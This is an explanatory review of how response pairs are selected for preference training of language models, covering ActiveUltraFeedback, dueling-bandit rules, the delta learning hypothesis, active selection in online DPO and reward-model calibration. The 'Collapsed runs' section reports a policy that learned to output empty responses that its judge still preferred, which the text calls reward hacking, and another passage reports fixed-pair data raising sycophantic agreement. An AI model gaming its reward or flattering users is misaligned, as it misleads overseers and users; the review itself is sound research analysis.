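In Google DeepMind's experiments, all the candidate responses to a prompt came from one language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of pairing responses from 30 models of very different ability. The rules that paired a good response with a bad one did best overall. Rules designed to find the best response did worse than random choice, including double Thompson sampling, which had done best in an earlier DeepMind study.

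### From 30 responses to one label

Melikidze and colleagues, most of whom work at ETH Zurich, presented the study at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and processed them 64 at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimates each response's reward. The average is the estimate, and the spread sets the error bar.
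3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses to each prompt.
4. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, acts as the judge. Its preferred response becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels so far, and the next 64 prompts follow.

The judge rates each of the two responses separately, from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average wins. To avoid ties, the method averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60% chance to a 5 and 40% to a 4, the rating is 4.6.

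The ensemble only helps to choose pairs. To test each finished dataset, Melikidze and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on it and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not on comparisons. The team tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well they recognise better responses in areas such as factuality, maths and safety. They tested the policies on four benchmarks, covering school maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge.

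### Dueling bandits

Three of the nine methods come from research on dueling bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, a gambler chooses repeatedly between machines with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two options at a time and learns only which one won. The aim is usually to find the option that beats each of the others more than half the time, without wasting too many rounds on poor ones. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) gives the usual measure of waste:

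regret = ½ × [P(best beats first option) − ½] + ½ × [P(best beats second option) − ½].

Suppose the best option beats one rival 73% of the time and another 95% of the time. Comparing it with the stronger rival adds 0.12 to regret, and comparing it with the weaker one adds 0.23. An algorithm that keeps regret low therefore soon stops comparing weak options. Avoiding them makes sense when people have to use the options while the algorithm learns, as when a website tests two rankings of search results on its visitors. Someone collecting training data doesn't have this reason to avoid bad responses.

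### Six rules and three responses

Suppose the ensemble gives three responses these rewards:

| Response | Estimated reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| C | 0 | −2 to 2 |

The ranges also limit each pair's odds. If A's reward is at its lowest and C's is at its highest, both are 2 and the odds are even. The most A's reward can exceed C's by is 6.

| Pair | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Width of the interval |
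|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 18% | 97% | 79 points |
| A beats C | 50% | 99.8% | 50 points |
| B beats C | 18% | 99.6% | 81 points |

**Random** choice takes each pair a third of the time.

**InfoMax** takes the pair with the widest interval, which is B and C. It ignores how good the responses are.

**Double Thompson sampling** draws a score for each response at random from its range and takes the highest scorer. A comes top in 81% of draws and B in the rest, while C never does. The rule then redraws until a different response comes top, so it pairs A with B. (If it reaches its limit on redraws, it picks the second response at random.)

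**MaxMinLCB** first estimates how low each response's chance of winning could be against its toughest opponent, and picks the response for which this figure is highest. The figure is 18% for A, 3% for B and 0.2% for C, so the rule picks A. It then pairs A with B, the opponent against which A's chance could be as low as 18%.

**DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling), one of two new rules from Melikidze and colleagues, takes the highest scorer from one random draw and the lowest scorer from another. It pairs A with C 74% of the time, B with C 19% of the time, and A with B the rest of the time.

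**DeltaUCB**, ActiveUltraFeedback's other new rule, picks the pair in which one response's chance of beating the other could be highest. Here it picks A against C, where that chance could be as high as 99.8%.

A rule based on information would rank the pair A and C last. If the ranges extend one standard deviation on either side of the estimates, the formula from the Stanford slides gives that pair a value of 0.20 and each of the other pairs about 0.50.

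### Gains for reward models and policies

Melikidze and colleagues also tested three methods that don't use the ensemble. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The original UltraFeedback procedure rates four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen uses no judge. It always labels the response from Qwen3-32B as chosen and the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected.

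The starting model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the four policy benchmarks. The table shows the gains over those scores, along with the judge's average ratings of the selected responses.

| Method | Chosen response's rating | Rejected response's rating | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Mean gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback procedure | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
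| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 in this average as insignificant. The DPO gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB are much larger, at 0.114 and 0.101 over five repeated runs. About half of DRTS's gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, DRTS gains 0.083, DeltaQwen 0.077 and random choice 0.036, so DeltaQwen no longer leads.

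The evidence for better reward models is weaker. On RewardBench 2, InfoMax does not differ significantly from random choice, given a significance threshold of 0.02. Over five runs, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs.

Tuning may explain part of the difference between the main results and the repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 ensemble settings for each adaptive rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score, while random choice had none to tune. DRTS's scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. If all 12 settings were equally good, the best of 12 scores would be about 0.04 too high, which is more than DRTS's lead over random choice. DeltaUCB's lead is larger and its scores varied less. DeltaUCB also beat random choice by more than 0.02 on three other prompt collections, whereas DRTS scored lower than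 random choice on one of them.

### Labels saved

For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback procedure or by the dueling-bandit rules. That is 83% to 92% fewer pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, about a third fewer, to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection.

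These figures count labels, but the method needs many more responses per label. Random choice on 60,000 prompts requires 120,000 responses, because only the two being compared have to be generated for each prompt. DRTS on 10,000 prompts requires 300,000, because it selects each pair from 30 responses. Generating the extra responses to save labels is worthwhile if experts label the pairs, but perhaps not if a cheap model does.

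The count also leaves out the preference labels used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model whose features the ensemble's networks use. These features probably helped the ensemble tell good responses from bad ones after only a few labels. In a specialist field without a good reward model, DRTS and DeltaUCB might take longer to find large gaps in quality.

### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB apply an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer the better of two responses, even if it could already write something better than both, because the improvement depends on the difference in quality, or delta, between the two.

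Geng and colleagues first tested this with a quality that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. Their model wrote 5.9 such sections per response on average. When they trained it to imitate responses with three sections, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three sections over two, the average rose to 81, because the model had learned to write more sections rather than to write three.

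Tülu 3 8B SFT was then trained on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of about the same ability, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 dataset, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings, had raised it to 63.0.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model there is a list of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between those weights and the ideal ones. Training moves the student in the direction

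weights of the better teacher − weights of the worse teacher.

When both lists are scaled to the same length, this difference always points partly towards the ideal weights, however bad the two teachers are. The difference also contains errors, but when there are many weights, these errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own. The student can therefore improve if training stops before it picks up too many of the new errors.

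In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, a larger gap improved performance until the chosen model's average rating was about 0.55 higher on a five-point scale, after which performance levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO may have taught the student to avoid good responses, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

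That could also explain the poor results of double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, whose rejected responses had average ratings above 4.5. These rules found excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that making the rejected one worse helps only to a limited extent. MaxMin's results fit the second claim, since it had the largest gap but did no better than DRTS. But a high-quality chosen response is not enough, because both dueling-bandit rules had better ones than DRTS and still did poorly.

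### Why lopsided pairs can help

A chess organiser learns about players only from results, so a game with a predictable result provides almost no information. DPO also learns from the text of the two responses. It makes the policy more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other, which can be useful even if the better one was known in advance. The clearest example is DeltaQwen, which used no judgements, so its labels provided no new information about which response was better. It still had the highest average gain after DPO.

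*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, whatever the gap in quality. The weight is σ(−z), where z measures how much more strongly the policy prefers the chosen response than it did at the start of training. At the first update z is zero, so every weight is one half. A pair whose winner is obvious to the ensemble can therefore still have a large effect on the policy. The same applies to the reward models in this experiment, which Melikidze and colleagues trained separately from the ensemble. Information gain measures how much the ensemble would learn from such a pair, but the final models may learn more.

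Large gaps also make the labels more reliable. In the example with three responses, the estimated rewards imply that a judge would prefer B to A 27% of the time but C to A only 5% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues cite this lower noise as one reason their rules succeed.

But correct labels are only part of the benefit. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an 8B model was trained on pairs of maths answers from a 4B model. Its score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the chosen answer, the rejected one, both or neither was correct, so differences in how the answers were written must have contributed to the gain.

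The advantage of large gaps also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also train directly on comparisons:

| Algorithm | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.137 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | +0.126 | +0.098 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.145 |

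Random pairs with SimPO did better than any of the selected pairs with DPO. With all 60,000 labels, switching from DPO to SimPO would therefore have helped more than choosing better pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best results with far fewer labels under all three algorithms.

These results don't refute the argument for near-ties, which is about a reward model that must judge every pair in a pool correctly. Double Thompson sampling was also used for a different purpose in DeepMind's experiment, where the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses from a single model. Comparisons between strong candidates are good training data for that task.

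### Learning the author instead of the quality

DeltaQwen's reward model was by far the worst, probably because the chosen response always came from the same model. A reward model can then predict the labels by recognising Qwen3-32B's style, which is little help in judging responses from other models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label:

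accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't make bullet points less predictive. In one of Curci and colleagues' datasets, the larger Qwen model's response was longer in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected answers to school maths problems.

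Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs were bad for DPO too. Data from several models, labelled by an AI judge, raised a small OLMo model's average score by 4.8 percentage points, while fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. This conflicts with DeltaQwen's strong DPO result and with *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO on pairs from the same two Qwen models, in their reasoning mode, raised a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 72.9, although further training on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5. Benchmark averages can also miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that fixed-pair data made an Olmo 3 model more likely to agree sycophantically with users than AI-judged data did.

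This problem should affect DRTS and DeltaUCB less because their responses come from 30 models. They would still reward any trait that strong models share and weak ones lack, such as writing longer answers. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that might help. It divides the gap in quality between two responses by how much they differ overall, so it favours pairs in which one response is much better but the two are otherwise similar.

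### Dependence on the judge and the pool

The judge may have put the dueling-bandit rules at a disadvantage. It rated the strongest models' responses close to the maximum of 5, which left little room to distinguish between them. A person comparing two excellent answers side by side might notice differences that separate ratings miss, and double Thompson sampling would then provide more useful labels. In one test, the judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of selection rules with human judges.

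However, weak rejected responses can help without an AI judge. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of programs, using software tests to check that the chosen program worked and the rejected one didn't. Rejected programs from smaller models worked better than failed attempts by the model being trained. A 14B model solved 63.3% of problems when trained with a 1B model's failures, up from 59.7% with its own. This supports pairing good answers with clearly worse ones in programming, though it doesn't test DRTS or DeltaUCB directly.

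The mix of models matters a great deal. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS with four different pools and trained a policy with DPO on each dataset:

| Models in the pool | Mean gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

DRTS lost most of its advantage when the pool contained only the largest models, and did about as well as double Thompson sampling had with the full pool. Even the best and worst of 15 strong responses may be too similar in quality for the policy to learn much from them. DRTS kept most of its gain with the ten-model pool, which produced a third as many responses as the full pool, so a developer could cut generation costs by using a smaller pool that deliberately includes a few weak models. If all the responses come from the policy in training, as in DeepMind's method, there may be no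 such weak responses to select.

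## Active and random selection in online preference training

DRTS and DeltaUCB chose from the responses of 30 models, but often all the candidates come from the policy being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-known selection rule under those conditions. The rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

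The experiments used online DPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A selection rule picks the prompts and pairs that will get labels.
3. A judge chooses the better response in each pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on these choices, and the updated policy writes the next responses.

Zhao and Jun do not settle how much a better reward model improves the policy trained on it. That question does not arise in online DPO because every label trains the policy directly.

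### The rule and its first test

The rule comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's output, estimated from a few sampled responses:

entropy ≈ −(average log-probability of a response).

Entropy is high when the policy could write many different responses to a prompt. It also tends to be higher for prompts with long answers, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

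Among the prompts with the highest entropy, the rule then picks the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin:

margin = |r(A) − r(B)|, where r = β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model).

This is the opposite of choosing near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that if the policy strongly favours one response and the judge prefers the other, the label corrects a confident mistake. DPO also gives such a label more weight. With a margin of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the judge disagrees with the policy and 0.12 if the judge agrees, compared with 0.5 for a margin of zero.

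However, nobody knows in advance which large margins are mistakes. If the policy is right in 60% of pairs with a margin of 2, their average weight is 0.42, less than a near-tie's. Pairs with large margins get more weight than near-ties on average only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them. The rule may instead help because responses with a large margin are usually quite different from each other, so it avoids wasting labels on near-duplicates.

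Muldrew and colleagues trained two small models, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a Pythia with 805 million. GPT-2's task was to complete film reviews positively, and Pythia's was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table shows average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

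| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

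The selection rule made no clear difference for the first 128 labels, because the policy was still identical to the starting model, so every margin was zero and the rule could not rank anything. After that, choosing by margin raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. On film reviews, the two-stage rule did as well as random selection with about a third fewer labels (512 rather than 768). Entropy alone was little better than random selection, and Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the margin without it because estimating entropy takes extra work.

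### The test on newer models

Oh and colleagues applied the two-stage rule to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness and helpfulness (from Anthropic's dataset) and general instruction following (from UltraFeedback). Each policy first learned from the preferred responses in its dataset, then trained with online DPO for 625 steps. They ran each setting three times with random selection and three times with active selection.

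The judges included three sizes of GPT-5 and reward models ranging from the weak DeBERTa to the strong Skywork-Reward-V2. Another reward model, Beaver-7B, was trained for safety and judged only harmlessness. In each setting, the same judge supplied the labels and measured the win rate against the starting policy. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in areas such as science and common sense, to detect damage that the win rate might not reflect.

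These are seven of the 27 settings, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Benchmark change in points: random | Benchmark change in points: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 (1.50) | −2.07 (0.87) |
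| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 (0.30) | +0.71 (0.17) |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 (0.68) | −0.58 (0.45) |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 (0.57) | −9.42 (18.90) |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 (15.78) | −9.50 (14.57) |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 (0.10) | +0.05 (0.03) |

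Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full-size GPT-5 as judge, active selection left Qwen2.5-7B no better than before DPO. In the three harmlessness settings with GPT-5-mini, active selection had lower win rates but slightly better benchmark accuracy.

The comparison covers policies only at the end of training. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, and on film reviews the margin rule's lead shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768. A rule that saved labels early on could show no advantage after thousands more. But this wouldn't explain why active selection finished well behind random selection in several settings.

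### Collapsed runs

Active selection did best where random selection sometimes ruined the policy. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection. The standard deviation across the three runs was 15.90, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. Under active selection, the model gained an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

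Oh and colleagues give an example of such a collapse, also with Gemma-2B and Beaver. The policy's responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500 every sampled response was empty, yet the judge preferred the policy to its starting version more than 70% of the time, perhaps because an empty response is harmless. This is reward hacking, and it would have looked like progress from the win rate alone. With DeBERTa as the judge, a collapsed Llama model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

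Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings like these. The evidence is weak, because training also collapsed under active selection. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points on average under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with Skywork under both selection methods.

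Average losses exceeded nine points in six settings under random selection and three under active selection. In each of these settings, the average and spread are consistent with one of the three runs having collapsed. If so, six of 81 runs collapsed under random selection and three of 81 under active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These collapses also account for nearly all of active selection's gains in win rate over random selection. Active selection had the higher win rate in all six settings where random selection had a collapse. Random selection was ahead in 17 of the other 21 settings, and active selection never led by more than 2 points in the remaining four.

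### The cost of choosing

On one Nvidia H200 chip, a cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Random selection can pick a prompt first and generate only the responses it needs. Active selection has to generate responses for a larger pool of prompts, then compute the responses' probabilities under both the current policy and the starting model, and it discards most of this work.

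Whether the extra computing time matters depends on the price of a label. If each cycle labelled 64 pairs, it would be less than three seconds per label. That is negligible if a person spends minutes on each comparison, but not if a small reward model supplies labels almost for free. Lin and colleagues make the same argument for ActiveDPO, which needs more computation per candidate than Muldrew and colleagues' rule because it also computes gradients. They shrink each gradient to 8,192 numbers to keep storage manageable.

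The computation may also have to be repeated for each new model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then trained both with DPO on the same three sets of comparisons. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. Comparisons chosen to suit one policy may therefore be less useful for its successor, while random selection isn't tailored to either.

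### Is there little left to gain?

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong modern pretrained models, which need only modest steering, and to fresh responses from the current policy. If most candidate pairs are already informative, random selection provides variety with almost no extra effort.

Some other results fit this explanation. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, compared selection rules on maths and physics problems, with 300 labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5 acted as the judge and had the correct answers for reference. They attribute one of the rules to Muldrew and colleagues, but their version picks the pairs with the *smallest* margins, so it tests near-ties. The table shows accuracy after the last round:

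| Model and problems | Before training | Random | Entropy, then near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

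Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger models, but their Qwen3-4B results suggest that room for improvement on the task matters more than the model's general strength. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve on school maths. On physics, where it had plenty, active selection beat random selection by 8 percentage points, although the test has only 156 questions, so the difference is 13 answers.

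Google DeepMind's experiments are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The policy was larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested, and its candidates were just as fresh, but choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement still beat random choice.

The explanation also can't account for the cases where active selection did much worse. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% under random selection and 66% under active selection, with standard deviations of only about one point. The choice of pairs clearly made a difference there, and active selection produced worse pairs than random selection.

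Lin and colleagues offer a more specific reason. They compared ActiveDPO with Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They argue that the implicit reward is often wrong early in training, so selecting pairs with large margins finds its mistakes. As the reward improves, more of the large-margin pairs are ones the policy already ranks correctly, and DPO gives these little weight. This could also explain some of Oh and colleagues' results, because a policy trained on such pairs would change less and gain less in win rate.

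*RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, on mazes and puzzles such as Sokoban. With 10,000 labels and an ensemble of three, active selection did barely better than uniform sampling when the models learned from scratch, but had a clear advantage when they were being fine-tuned. The paper attributes this to a new model being about equally uncertain everywhere, while a partly trained one is most uncertain where its earlier data had gaps. If that is right, active selection needs uncertainty to vary across the data as well as be accurately measured.

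### The missing error bars

Neither entropy nor the reward margin measures epistemic uncertainty about human preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the policy has learned which kind people like. A factual question can have low entropy even though nobody has checked whether people prefer a short answer or a detailed one.

The margin corresponds to the difference between two chess ratings, without the rating deviations. If two pairs both have a margin of 2, the rule treats them the same, even if one resembles thousands of labelled pairs and the other resembles none. Glicko or TrueSkill would give the unfamiliar pair a much wider error bar.

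Oh and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against this rule in online DPO, not against uncertainty-aware selection in general. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no model above seven billion parameters. Muldrew and colleagues had themselves suggested that future work model epistemic uncertainty explicitly.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated a setting closer to chess, in which 100 items with fixed true values were compared repeatedly. Its best method was a Swiss tournament that favoured pairs with a high p(1 − p). This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. But this method has no error bars either, and the simulation trained no language model. The simulation also compared each item dozens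 of times, while in online DPO the policy keeps replacing its responses.

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) describes a closer equivalent for online DPO, tested on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. The method estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that repeated predictions vary, much as they would across an ensemble. For each prompt, it makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how often the policy's best response would beat one from the starting model. It then selects the prompts where the two estimates are furthest apart.

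This method generally produced higher win rates than uniform selection, especially later in training. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs and the larger GPT-4o judged the results, so labelling and judging were at least partly separate. However, Mehta and colleagues describe their results as somewhat noisy because they could run each experiment only a few times.

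## Calibration of uncertainty estimates in reward models

For each pair of responses, an uncertainty-aware reward model gives a probability that judges will prefer the first and an error bar for how far off its estimate may be. Selection rules use both, so each needs its own test. The probabilities are accurate if judges choose the first response in about 90% of the pairs for which the model gave it 90%. The error bars are informative if the model's errors tend to be larger where the bars are wider, which may not hold even when the probabilities are accurate.

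### Expected calibration error

For the first test, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), typically with the predictions sorted into ten groups:

ECE = the sum over groups of (group's share of all pairs) × |average prediction − share that came true|.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance that judges will prefer a particular output in each of 100 pairs, and they prefer it in 75. The gap between the predicted and observed rates is 0.15. In another 300 pairs, the model predicts a 60% chance, and judges prefer the predicted output in 192, or 64%, for a gap of 0.04. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the pairs, giving 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.04, or about 0.07. The larger gap also matters for choosing pairs, because if the true chance is 75%, a comparison provides about twice as much information, measured by p(1 − p), as the predicted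 90% implies.

ECE can be too low because errors within a group cancel out. If judges agreed on all of one half of a group and 80% of the other half, the average would match a prediction of 0.9 and the gap would be zero. Chance can also make ECE too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically be off by about 0.02 in a group of 100 pairs at 0.9, and these gaps don't cancel out between groups because ECE uses absolute values.

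Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, which can distort ECE. Suppose a model gives the response it favours a 75% chance of winning in every pair, and judges agree with it 75% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if the calculation uses only the probability of the response listed first, that response wins every time and the ECE comes out at 0.375. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out this problem, and counting each pair in both orders solves it. The paper also found that ECE fell as the labels got noisier, perhaps because noise made the reward model less confident, so a lower ECE doesn't always mean a better reward model.

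### Four kinds of error bar

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of reward models' scores. The ETH Zurich group that wrote it shares members with the group that developed ActiveUltraFeedback.

| Method | Source of the error bar |
|---|---|
| Small-network ensemble | Spread of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model |
| Adapter ensemble | Spread of eight versions of the language model, each with its own small set of added weights |
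| Dropout | Spread of 20 predictions from a DPO-trained policy, with different parts switched off at random |
| Bayesian linear layer | A formula based on the features of the training pairs, with the language model fixed |

The linear layer's error bar resembles the one in D-optimal design, but it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which would need recalculating after every update. In an ensemble, networks that make the same prediction for every pair could still give very different scores, because only reward differences affect predictions. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise rewards that move away from zero.

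Each method was trained on three datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tülu 3 preference data (273,000). Some reward models started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The models were tested on RewardBench, which has chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning questions.

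Besides ECE, Yang and colleagues calculated a bound calibration error. Each response has a range of plausible rewards, and when two responses are compared, the ends of their ranges give the lowest and highest plausible chance that one beats the other. The bound error measures how far the actual share of wins falls outside these limits. It penalises only ranges that are too narrow, so a model that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would have a perfect score.

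A third measure, the ranking score, rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction is confident if the two responses' reward ranges don't overlap. With W for the share of correct predictions, the version used in the comparison is

score = (confident and correct) / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs. It is confident about 40 of those and about 4 of the 20 it gets wrong, so its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or 0.37. Without error bars, the same model would be confident about every pair, and its score would rise to 0.40. A model can therefore score higher even though it doesn't indicate which of its predictions may be wrong. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by considering only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01 on separate validation data, then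 picking those with the highest ranking score.

### No method came out ahead everywhere

The Bayesian linear layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small-network ensemble did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Both did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the language model's features during training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters more than the method, and that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already trained to predict preferences.

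This advice has a drawback that the scores don't measure. The fixed features of a Skywork model were learned from about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. If the model learned a bias from those comparisons, the error bars of the linear layer and the small networks wouldn't reflect it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) mostly stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The main exception was the small-network ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error rose sharply. Small models gave many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response. Larger models were right more often, but their confident mistakes didn't fall as quickly as their confident correct predictions rose, so their ranking scores improved less and less with size.

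The probabilities were therefore reasonably accurate, but the comparison doesn't show that wider error bars went with larger errors. If every response had an error bar of the same width, only predictions with a large reward gap would count as confident. Models are usually right more often when the gap is large, so the ranking score could still look good even though the error bars didn't help identify which predictions to distrust.

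### When disagreement is a poor guide to error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the uncertainty estimates more directly. They trained ensembles to predict people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They started each member from the same pretrained language model, gave it a randomly initialised final layer, and trained all its layers on its own random half of the comparisons.

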